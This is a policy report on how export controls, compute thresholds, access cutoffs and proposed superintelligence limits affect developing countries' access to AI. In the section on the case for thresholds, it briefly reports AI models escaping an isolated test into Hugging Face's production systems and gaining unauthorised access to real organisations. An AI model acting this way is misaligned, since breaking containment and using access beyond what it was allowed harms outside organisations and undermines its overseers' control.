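An AI model uses a share of one server for a few seconds to answer a question, but training it takes thousands of chips working together for months. The developer runs trillions of words through the model, compares its prediction of each next word with the real one, and adjusts billions of internal numbers slightly each time. The chips must constantly exchange results over very fast links, so renting a few old chips in ten different cities would not work.

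At 40 per cent of top speed, Cassava's first 3,000 chips, if all were H100s, would need more than two and a half years to train a model with 10^26 operations, a scale the largest models had passed by early 2025, and the 12,896 H100s in India's first round would need over seven months if they could be linked. Linking them is unlikely because they belong to several companies. Either model would be well behind the leaders by the time it was finished.

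Falling prices also depend on other people's large clusters, because part of the drop comes from small models trained to imitate large ones, which have to be built first. Prices fall for abilities that the leading models reached earlier, while the cost of building the most advanced models has grown two to three times a year for nine years, according to CSIS.

That may be all a ministry of agriculture needs. Developers can also adapt an open-weight model to local needs at a small part of the cost of building one, and the V100s of the Compute South are good enough for some of that work. Training a model to a given level of capability is getting cheaper too, and Sarvam AI has launched Indian models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. But the number of chips in one place and the rules on who may buy them still matter when a country wants to compete with the leading companies, or to decide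 what goes into a model from the start, for example because existing models were trained on very little text in its languages.

### Sorting the cases

| Case | What happened to licences | Main cause of any shortage |
|---|---|---|
| India's public programme | Not needed | Too few users, and limits of money, data and skills |
| Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Delayed from 2023, later granted through deals | Deliberate denial, since lifted |
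| Malaysia | Not needed until November 2026, no known refusal | Side effect of controls on China, so far mostly uncertainty |
| Cassava's African sites | Not needed except in Egypt | Cost of capital, power and weak demand |

Whether the Gulf states were denied chips depends on how one treats a delay with conditions attached. This report counts it as denial because the buyers would have had the chips sooner without Washington's conditions. Malaysia is the least settled case. If BIS approves most applications within weeks, the harm will be limited to paperwork and some cancelled Chinese tenancies. If it refuses many of them, Malaysian companies will have lost chips they could have paid for and powered.

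The controls have affected richer buyers most and the countries with the least computing power least. That could change if an African project succeeds. Cassava's South African site needs no licence, but Malaysia's data centres didn't need one either until Washington began to worry about who was renting them.

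## Could AI safety rules shut developing countries out?

Export controls on chips target particular countries and companies, while AI safety rules more often apply to anyone whose computing power reaches a set threshold. A Malaysian developer would probably find that fairer than the licence requirement of November 2026. But someone still has to choose the threshold, and a developer who never comes near it may depend on models that the rules affect.

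### Why regulators want to govern compute

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Governments have little hope of keeping track of the first three, because data and algorithms are easy to copy and people change jobs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) bases its case for compute governance on the fact that chips are physical objects. Only one company can use a chip at a time, so regulators can find, count and withhold them.

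Large numbers of chips are easy to find. A site with 50,000 H100s needs a substation and cooling plant that show up in satellite photographs. Regulators can count compute because chips have measurable speeds, memory and bandwidth. They can withhold it because so few firms supply it, and only one, ASML of the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. For these reasons the paper compares compute with uranium.

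Compute also gives regulators some indication of risk, since models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. It is a poorer guide to how people use a model after training. Widespread use takes a lot of computing power in total, but that computing can be spread across many places because anyone can download a published model and run it. Rules on compute therefore work best on the few largest training runs, and the paper recommends leaving small-scale computing alone.

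According to the paper, governments could also use their knowledge of compute to direct some of it to countries that have little. So far, laws and bills have mostly used that knowledge to monitor developers and enforce rules on them.

### Four tools and whom they would affect

The mildest tool is the reporting threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order set one at 10^26 training operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Developers calculate their own totals, and a threshold places no burden on those below it.

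Cloud companies could also check who their customers are, as banks do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those that trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Few companies would have been reported, but everybody abroad who opened an account would have had to prove their identity. This would have mattered most where there is no local alternative. A start-up in Kinshasa renting eight chips for a weekend would have needed much the same documents as a company renting eight thousand. The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule.

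Licences for large training runs go further, because developers would have to wait for permission, and a regulator could stop a dangerous model before it was trained. The threshold again determines how many firms need a licence, but it also matters which government grants it. A Ghanaian company renting a data centre in Finland would probably have to apply to a European authority, and Ghana's own regulator would have no part in the decision.

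Location checks on chips rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. A chip in Jakarta, 900 kilometres from Singapore, could answer a server there in as little as 9 milliseconds. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer in under 26 milliseconds proves that the chip is not there. But if a slow line from Jakarta delays the answer to 40 milliseconds, the check can't rule out Shenzhen, even though the chip has not moved.

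An honest owner with a bad connection would therefore have trouble passing the check, especially in South-East Asia. Chips in Africa and Latin America are far enough from China that they could pass with much slower responses. The check would apply to every controlled chip, including the eight in a university's server room.

### How high the thresholds are

The European Union has the lowest computing thresholds for regulating AI models of any major market. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate text, images or video normally counts as general-purpose, and its developer has to document how it was trained. Above 10^25, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" and also requires its developer to test its safety and report serious incidents. The Act covers anyone who puts a model on the European market,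 wherever they are based. California's law on frontier models, which took effect in January 2026, starts at 10^26 and applies its heaviest duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million a year. South Korea's AI law also uses 10^26.

As a common rule of thumb, the number of operations needed to train a language model is six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it is trained on. Falcon 180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens. By this rule, its training took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, making it one of the largest well-documented runs in a developing country other than China.

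The Indian government granted Sarvam AI the use of 4,096 H100 chips for six months. At 40 per cent of top speed, those chips could perform at most 2.6 × 10^25 operations in that time. Sarvam trained two models and presumably spent some of the time on experiments, so neither model is likely to have used that much.

| Operations | What it marks |
|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU line for a general-purpose model |
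| 3.8 × 10^24 | Falcon 180B (Emirates) |
| 10^25 | EU line for presumed systemic risk |
| 2.6 × 10^25 | Sarvam's whole grant, if it had all gone into one model |
| 10^26 | Californian and South Korean lines |

Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million H100-hours. Even at the lowest price bid in India, roughly $1.50 an hour, that would cost more than $100 million, and a firm that can spend that much can also afford a compliance lawyer. The European threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 operations, costs a tenth as much to reach. Cassava's first 3,000 chips, if they were all H100s and were used for nothing else, would reach it in a little over three months. An ambitious African project could therefore fall under the European rule long before the Californian one.

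Most developers in poorer countries adapt existing models, and the European guidelines largely exempt them from the obligations of model providers. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model counts as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and most adaptations use a tiny fraction of that.

Fixed thresholds affect more developers as computing gets cheaper. GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model widely believed to have passed 10^25 operations, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 such models. The European Commission can change its threshold. If it doesn't raise it, a rule written for a few very large companies will apply to some national projects within a few years.

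### Who draws the line

Critics in developing countries worry more about who sets the thresholds than about who crosses them today. LaForge cites a review of nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines issued between 2011 and 2023, of which Latin America and Africa produced 7 per cent. Countries without AI data centres are still bound by rules written elsewhere, because they use data centres abroad. A developer in Accra who rents chips in Frankfurt has to meet the requirements of the provider's government as well as her own, and Ghana cannot change that by rewriting its AI law.

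The complaint is stronger when the rule is a freeze or a cap. LaForge argues that pausing AI development, or creating an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, would entrench the power of rich countries' big companies. The uranium comparison does not answer this complaint, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so India could not join on the same terms as them.

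Even some supporters of a slowdown share the concern. *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (MK, 2026), a column in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, argues that India should press for a temporary and verifiable pause. But it warns that a pause without wider access and public computing power would "merely freeze the existing hierarchy."

How much a limit preserves the gaps between companies depends on its design. If every company has to stop where it is, all the gaps remain. A single ceiling for everybody would narrow them, since the leaders would have to stop while the others kept advancing. Many proposals fall between the two, with a ceiling that a company may pass once it has proved that its safeguards work. The leading companies would probably pass it first, because they already employ the people who design the tests. A latecomer might reach the ceiling years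 later and then wait for an evaluator who has no reason to act quickly. Most critics seem to be objecting to the first design, and their objection applies differently to the other two.

### The case for thresholds

Supporters of thresholds reply that the rules apply to very few firms, and the figures support this for now. They also point out that poor countries are exposed to the dangers of AI even though they did not build it.

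The incidents that MK lists from 2026 give this argument some support. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Developers in Kampala and Bengaluru also download models from Hugging Face. They had no say in the test that went wrong, and a rule requiring American laboratories to contain their experiments would protect them without placing any burden on them.

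This reply is convincing for rules on reporting and testing, which don't stop anyone from buying anything. It is less convincing for customer checks and location checks, because those apply to small users as well. It also doesn't address the complaint about who writes the rules. A Ugandan developer could want strict limits on OpenAI and still object to having no vote on those limits.

### When someone else can switch off the model

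A hospital that only wants to use AI has little reason to care about training thresholds. Its risk is that a company or government will cut off access to the finished model, as happened to everybody in June 2026.

The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic complained that the government had given it no details of the security concern, India's Deccan Chronicle reported (2026, *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access*). The company turned both models off worldwide and called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). It probably had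 no quick way to tell which users were foreigners. The department then lifted the controls, and access returned on 1 July (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*).

The order was technology denial by any definition, but it lasted less than three weeks and treated Britain and Bangladesh alike. Other models, including Anthropic's older ones, stayed available. Still, it undermines much of the optimism about poorer countries' access, which assumes that they can do without chips because they can always use a model over the internet. Even the AI Diffusion Rule had allowed such remote use.

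Companies themselves also restrict access to their strongest systems. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a selected group of mostly American companies so that they could fix flaws in widely used software before attackers found them with similar tools. A bank in Lagos benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, but it could not use the model to inspect its own programs, which nobody else is likely to check.

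Some countries have no access at all. Until late September 2026, Claude was not available in the Democratic Republic of Congo. *The Quiet Competence of Being “Late” to the AI Party* (Mbaya, 2026) describes how people there got in through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. They were breaking the terms of service and could lose their accounts, and many needed a friend abroad to pay. A start-up could not promise customers that a product built this way would still work the next month.

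The Congolese government announced the opening of access after what it called official outreach to Anthropic. A local group had also been campaigning for it. Neither the ministry nor the company has explained the change. Mbaya's main complaint is that Anthropic publishes a list of supported countries but doesn't say why it leaves others off, so a government that wants to be added does not know what to fix. Sanctions law, tax registration or a lack of payment services could each explain an exclusion, but Mbaya says there is no evidence for any of them in this case. Without the company's reasons, the exclusion can't be classed as deliberate denial or as a side effect.

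Sanctions can cut off ordinary software in the same way. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owns about 49 per cent. A few days later Microsoft suspended the company's email and Teams accounts, although India does not recognise European sanctions. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services before the end of the month. The quick reversal suggests that the law had not clearly required the suspension and that Microsoft had acted as a precaution.

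Nayara could sue because Microsoft does a lot of business in India and has to take the courts there seriously. Few suppliers would feel the same pressure from a court in Kinshasa. If AI comes to run refineries, hospitals or tax offices, a foreign company acting on cautious legal advice could stop their operations as well as their email.

### How far open-weight models help

Nobody can switch off a model that is already on the user's own machine. The June order had no effect on open-weight models such as Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Sunflower, a Ugandan language model that handles several local languages, was built on Qwen 3. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, reports that developers have published more than 150,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, and 83,000 derived from Google's models.

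Munga warns against treating this as a choice of China over America. Sunflower's developer has since used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Gemma's smaller versions cost about as much to train as Qwen 3 but need less computing power to run, fit on phones and can handle speech, which is useful where many people do not read. South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, has also refused to align the country with either Washington or Beijing on AI, according to *South Africa Will Not Pick a Side Between US and Chinese AI* (Whitehead, 2026). Open weights make this easier because a developer can use models from both countries.

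Downloadable models offer only limited protection. A large model still needs expensive chips to run, and a ministry without them has to rent a server from a provider that can refuse. If Alibaba and Google stopped publishing new versions, the models already on Ugandan computers would keep working but fall further behind each year. At present, American and Chinese export rules do little to prevent publication.

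Safety rules are more likely than export controls to threaten open weights. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot withdraw it or monitor how they use it. A law requiring developers to be able to shut off the most capable models would therefore in effect forbid their open release. The EU has not gone that far, but it exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements only if they pose no systemic risk. Rules that apply only above a threshold no Ugandan company will reach could still deprive Ugandan companies of the next model they would have built on.

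Published model weights cannot be withdrawn, so the US government cannot use them to cut off users in Kampala, but it cannot cut off criminals either. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* treats published weights as a gap in what compute rules can reach. The same gap guarantees access to these models for developers in countries that suppliers distrust.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

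On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may surpass people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

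OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, an idea that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A score of 8 means that, on average, predicting the next token is as uncertain as choosing between eight equally likely ones. The score depends on the test text. If that text were mostly English, a model trained for Luganda would score badly and stay well within the limit, however well it handled Luganda.

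For most developing countries the direct effect would be nil, since nobody there is close to building superintelligence. The proposal is also nearer to a ceiling than to a freeze, so in principle it would let others catch up. The indirect effects are harder to predict:

- If the leaders slow down, the cheap models trained to imitate theirs may improve more slowly a year or two later.
- Without any limit, the gap could grow faster. Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister in a letter that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this speeds up development. Liam Byrne, a member of parliament, published the exchange in which the prime minister read it out (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).
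- Companies could pass a limit internally and release weaker versions to the public. The proposal would then restrict what outsiders can use more than what the leaders have.

Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if one did not. They write that society has to decide how far superintelligence should exceed people, but the agreement they describe is among laboratories, few of which are in developing countries. They also observe in OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future* that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. The government of a country such as Indonesia or Brazil could cite that observation to object to their proposal.

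### The Manchester Compact

The same day, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will seek this "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four guardrails for the agreement. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check developers' work. Finally, AI should be a force for good, "built for science and medicine and kept out of the hands of bad actors."

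The first three would mostly bind the companies that build the strongest models. Rules on disclosure might even help poorer countries, whose governments have no laboratories of their own to test what a new model can do. The fourth deserves the most attention because it implies vetting users. The announcement does not mention developing countries, or specify who would decide or how a refused country could appeal.

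Burnham offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. A Kenyan regulator could use that help to assess a foreign model before approving it for clinics. That help would not give Kenya computing power or guarantee its access to a model.

The G20 is a better forum for developing states than an agreement among laboratories. Its members include Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa and the African Union. But it leaves out most of the Global South, and membership does not guarantee an invitation. In November 2025 President Trump said he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit in Miami. The British institute plans to publish details of new international standards before that meeting, so the first draft will come from one of the countries already leading in AI safety.

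### What developing countries have said

No developing country's government seems to have responded publicly to either proposal in the first few days. Their earlier statements give some idea of what they might say, though India's are much easier to find than other countries'.

At a United Nations dialogue on AI governance in July, Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, said that India wanted to preserve human oversight of AI, which is close to Burnham's central principle. He added that the Global South would have to close its capacity gaps before it could take a meaningful part in governance (Prokerala, 2026, *India remains committed to shape safe AI future*). India would therefore find it easy to endorse the compact's aim but could still insist on getting help first. In September its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told a meeting of Global South countries that AI must not create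 new divides (Hindustan Times, 2026, *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South*).

The BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, met in New Delhi the same month, while the heads of the largest American laboratories were calling for slower AI development. MK notes that the group asked for access, safety and cooperation in its declaration but proposed no restraint on the most advanced models. Several members probably saw no reason to pursue one. Russia and China would be wary of any limit designed by Americans, and the other members have no such models to restrain.

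Indian commentators disagree about how much attention India should give to frontier AI. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) thought adopting AI more widely and dealing with its consequences were more immediate concerns for India than a slowdown, because India is not developing the most advanced systems. Business Standard's column *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026) argued instead that India cannot be a bystander to superintelligence. Experts interviewed for Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) wanted India to make its own rules on deepfakes and cyberattacks, which already threaten people there.

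MK's proposal, the most specific, is for India to open talks with the United States, China and the other leading states on a limited agreement to slow development, with outside inspectors and a fixed date for review. The review date would matter a good deal to latecomers, because without one they would have to persuade the leaders to reconsider the limit, and the leaders would have little reason to agree.

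## What access do developing states ask for, and what have they been given?

Countries that are late to develop AI can reasonably ask for something in return for accepting limits on it. Developing countries have been setting out their requests since 2024, mostly in texts they negotiated with supplier governments. Those texts contain a good deal about money, machines and training but very little about export controls.

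### What they have asked for

The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which China drafted and the Assembly adopted without a vote on 1 July 2024. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued that most people in developing countries had not yet had real access to AI, according to China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024). In the resolution, governments encouraged one another to share knowledge, train staff, set up joint laboratories and increase funding for poorer countries. They also wanted developers to use training data in more languages.

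The General Assembly resolution committed states to very little. Technology transfer is to happen "on mutually agreed terms", so a supplier can set its own price or refuse. The Secretary-General was to report on developing countries' difficulties "within existing resources", meaning without extra money. The Assembly identified a lack of connectivity and skills as a fundamental challenge but made no reference to chips, computing power or export controls.

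The text comes closest to addressing export restrictions when it calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment", but that call covers only AI systems that are "safe, secure and trustworthy". A supplier could argue that a system is not secure in the hands of a buyer it distrusts. China reserves its complaint about export restrictions for its resolutions on peaceful uses, which 53 governments regularly oppose. Omitting the complaint from this text probably made consensus possible.

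In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement without legal force. It went further on computing power, listing it with open models and open training data among the resources that poorer countries should be able to access. It also provided for an international scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue open to every government. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, over American objections, and the dialogue first met in July. Of all the demands, the one for a seat where governments discuss the rules has come closest to being met. But neither body has power over suppliers, and the United States told the Security Council in 2025 that it rejects international control of AI.

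The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is largely a list of things for member states to do, such as building data centres, collecting data, training engineers and writing laws. It seeks mainly investment and partnership from outsiders. This suggests that African governments probably did not see foreign export licensing as their main obstacle.

The BRICS leaders were more pointed at their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, calling for open-source AI, the sharing of technology and global rules under United Nations leadership, according to Cardoso (2025), in *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said that AI must not be "a privilege for the few", as D'Auria reported in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*. Open source was an easy demand for this group because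 the leading Chinese companies already published many of their models and the other members had few valuable ones to give away. American companies that sell access to closed models would have borne most of the cost.

India had the best chance to turn such requests into commitments when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The summit declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 endorsers, including the United States, China, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund; 90 of them are countries. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times in under a thousand words. Its part on access to AI resources rests on a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, of which the endorsers "take note", a phrase that signals neither approval nor disapproval in UN usage.

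| Demand | July 2024 resolution | New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No discriminatory controls | A "non-discriminatory business environment" | Not mentioned |
| Computing power | "Access to infrastructure", with no mention of computing | A voluntary charter on AI resources |
| Open models | Encouragement to weigh their benefits and risks | Open-source applications "where appropriate" |
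| Training | Courses, joint laboratories and training centres | Voluntary principles on reskilling |
| A say in the rules | Support for taking part in international forums | No new forum |

Fortune (2026) judged the summit "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and the United States endorsed the declaration. Nine months later, the United States began requiring licences for chip exports to the other three, and the declaration gave them no grounds to object.

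Suppliers have agreed most readily to provide training, which is cheap and builds goodwill. They have been less willing to provide computing power, which is expensive, or to drop controls that they believe protect them. Which demand would help most also depends on the country. Malaysia would gain most from an end to discriminatory controls, because its companies can pay for chips. That change would make almost no difference in Malawi, which would benefit far more from donated computing time.

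### What China has offered

China's offer dates from October 2023, when it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative and criticised technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI. In its July 2025 action plan, the government called AI an "international public good" (Xinhua, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025, reprinted by Digital Watch).

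An organisation has backed the offer since 16 July 2026, when 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Indonesia among the signatories. Ten of the founders were African, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Togo, had signed by the end of the month. One of WAICO's objectives is to increase access to AI technologies and services, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (RCC, 2026).

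China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as a push to shape governance outside the United Nations system. Brazil and Indonesia signed its founding agreement, although a year earlier they had joined the other BRICS leaders in asking for the United Nations to lead. They may see no conflict, because the agreement refers to the purposes of the UN Charter and António Guterres, the Secretary-General, attended the ceremony. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO gives developing countries a seat, but in an organization hosted in Shanghai by China, their main supplier.

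WAICO has produced little so far. In November 2026 China became the first member to ratify the agreement. According to Xinhua, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, told a briefing that the organisation had 38 founding members and that China would work to get it running.

Xi Jinping (2026), China's president, made more specific promises in his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over five years. It will set up AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and help 30 countries use MAZU, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. Shared equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the training places come to about seven per country per year. Xi did not mention any sum of money or chips.

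Some training has already taken place. An article by a Fudan University researcher, published by the Chinese-led World Internet Conference (2026), mentions new courses in 2026 for South-East Asian, Central Asian and Arab countries. It gives no number of participants, so we cannot tell how much of the promise these courses cover.

China's most useful contribution to developing countries has been its open-weight models, which came from companies rather than an aid programme. Many have licences that let anyone use, change and sell them. The models include some Chinese censorship, although developers can train part of it out. The Chinese government does not guarantee the supply, and its draft export list would require an automatic licence for new releases.

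Chinese infrastructure generally comes with a loan and a Chinese contractor. In 2019, for example, Kenya agreed a deal worth about $170 million for Huawei to build a data centre and provide related services at Konza, a new city south of Nairobi, with concessional Chinese finance. The Export-Import Bank of China normally requires borrowers to spend at least half of such a loan on Chinese goods and services. Such a data centre can host a government's records, but it is not an AI cluster. China has few AI chips to spare for AI clusters abroad because Huawei cannot meet demand at home.

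### What the United States has offered

Under President Biden, the American offer still resembled aid. In September 2024 the State Department and eight companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, announced a partnership worth more than $100 million for computing credits, training and local data in developing countries. The Trump administration closed USAID, the American aid agency, in 2025 and has concentrated on exports.

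The American AI Exports Program is the main instrument. The International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department agency that runs it, says one of its aims is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. Groups of companies had submitted 78 applications by July, according to the agency's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

The US Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups on 16 November. According to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), American diplomats will present the groups' packages to foreign governments as a "menu", and the chosen companies get faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal finance. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the administration's new term for AI.) From 30 November, companies could also apply for help with single deals without offering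 a full package.

Salesforce's package, for example, consists of AI agents that run on the company's own cloud service, on American infrastructure. A ministry that bought it might answer citizens' questions faster, but it would own no chips and no model. Salesforce could also suspend the service, so the package offers little reassurance to a government worried about being cut off. The government would also have to pay for the service, perhaps with an American loan.

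In June, five months before the selection, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme might add little. They argued that the administration should use it as a tool of economic policy abroad instead of approving deals that companies would make anyway. Their concern was American influence, but the argument also applies to developing countries, because packages that go to customers who could already afford them do not widen access.

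The Commerce Department's new chip rule took effect three days after the groups were named. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), contains a warning to governments as well as buyers. If a country tolerates evasion, Washington may restrict imports from it, impose new licence requirements or downgrade its status under export law. Countries therefore have to police their own data centres to keep their access to American chips.

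Qatar received the largest offer of the month. U.S. officials will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. The buyers must control physical and remote access, check their customers' identities and accept American monitoring. Qatar had already agreed to an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, including investment in the United States.

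Qatar has yet to receive most of the chips these authorisations cover. The total of 300,000 is about one chip for every ten people in the country. Even if every chip were an H100, that would be six times as many as the AI Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary middle-tier country buy under licence. Qatar belongs to the Group of 77, but few other members could pay for chips worth tens of billions of dollars. America has delivered far more computing power than China has, and nearly all of it has gone to places that had the money for chips but needed permission to buy them.

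### Trading access for restraint

Both suppliers set conditions separately for each customer. Several proposals would instead create a general agreement in which countries accept limits on dangerous AI in return for guaranteed access to the rest.

The model for such access is Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. He proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency, which would put it to peaceful use in other countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and to check that nobody diverts it to weapons.

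*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024), an essay for the website Lawfare, adapts the idea to AI. It proposes that the United States and its allies commit to regulating their own most advanced AI, sharing the benefits of safe AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and acting together so that states outside the group could not undercut the first two commitments. The last commitment would rely partly on export controls, so the proposal would keep a measure that developing countries complain about but offer them benefits in return.

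*Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then all at OpenAI, took up only the inspection half of the nuclear model. It proposed an international authority that could inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, but did not promise access in return. A shared computing pool would instead start with access. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a global fund that could take contributions of money, computing power and models, and at the New Delhi summit Guterres called for $3 billion for such a fund.

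| Arrangement | What receiving countries would give | What they would get | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Safety rules at home and help with controls on outsiders | A share of AI's benefits | Mostly each government |
| Agency on the nuclear model | Inspection of large data centres | Technology and technical help | International inspectors |
| Shared computing pool | Respect for the pool's rules | Free or cheap computing time | The pool's operator |
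| Existing Gulf deals | Investment, security rules, distance from Chinese suppliers | Licences for chips | American officials |

A general bargain is difficult because most developing countries have very little restraint to offer. A promise by Malawi not to build superintelligence is worth nothing to Washington, since Malawi was not going to build it anyway. The Gulf states could give up Chinese equipment and Chinese partners, and they also had money and cheap energy. Some other countries could promise to stop chips from going on to China, which is worth a good deal from Malaysia but not much from a country with no chips.

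Checking compliance would also be harder than it is for the IAEA. Nuclear inspectors measure material, and they treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly what a first bomb would need. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability, so an AI agency would have to revise any similar threshold every year or so. Its inspectors could count the chips in a large data centre, but they would need the operator's records to learn what the chips had been computing. A pool avoids most of these problems, because its operator runs the machines and can see each user's load.

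The hardest problem is how to respond when a recipient breaks the bargain. A supplier can switch off remote access. After selling chips, it can still refuse repairs, software updates and replacements, and the chips will be out of date in about five years. It has no such leverage once it has handed over a copy of a model's weights, and the new owner can remove the model's safety training at little cost. Canada had the same problem with the reactor it supplied to India, which produced the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test.

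A recipient country ranks these forms of access in the opposite order. It is safest with weights on its own machines and least safe with a remote service that Washington can stop, as it did in June 2026. Any guarantee strong enough to satisfy the recipient leaves the supplier with no way to enforce the recipient's promises. Nuclear power partly avoids this problem because reactors need fresh fuel every year or two, so both sides have a reason to keep their word. Chips, unlike weights, resemble fuel in this respect. I therefore expect a workable bargain to consist mainly of chips and computing time, with open weights only for models that suppliers would publish anyway.

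The nuclear fuel stockpile Eisenhower proposed never reached the scale he described. The IAEA eventually opened a bank of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, which received its uranium in 2019, 66 years after his speech. The bank holds 90 tonnes, about enough to load one large reactor, as a last resort for countries whose supply fails for political reasons. Some developing states had feared that suppliers would use the bank as an argument against letting them enrich uranium themselves. A computing pool could have the same effect if suppliers pointed to it whenever a country wanted its own chips.

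The sums are also small. At $30,000 a chip, $3 billion would buy 100,000 H100s, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. The whole developing world would share a third of what Qatar alone is allowed. The chips would still transform research at universities that now have none, so the pool may be better value as aid than as payment for restraint.

### What ozone, climate and patent talks suggest

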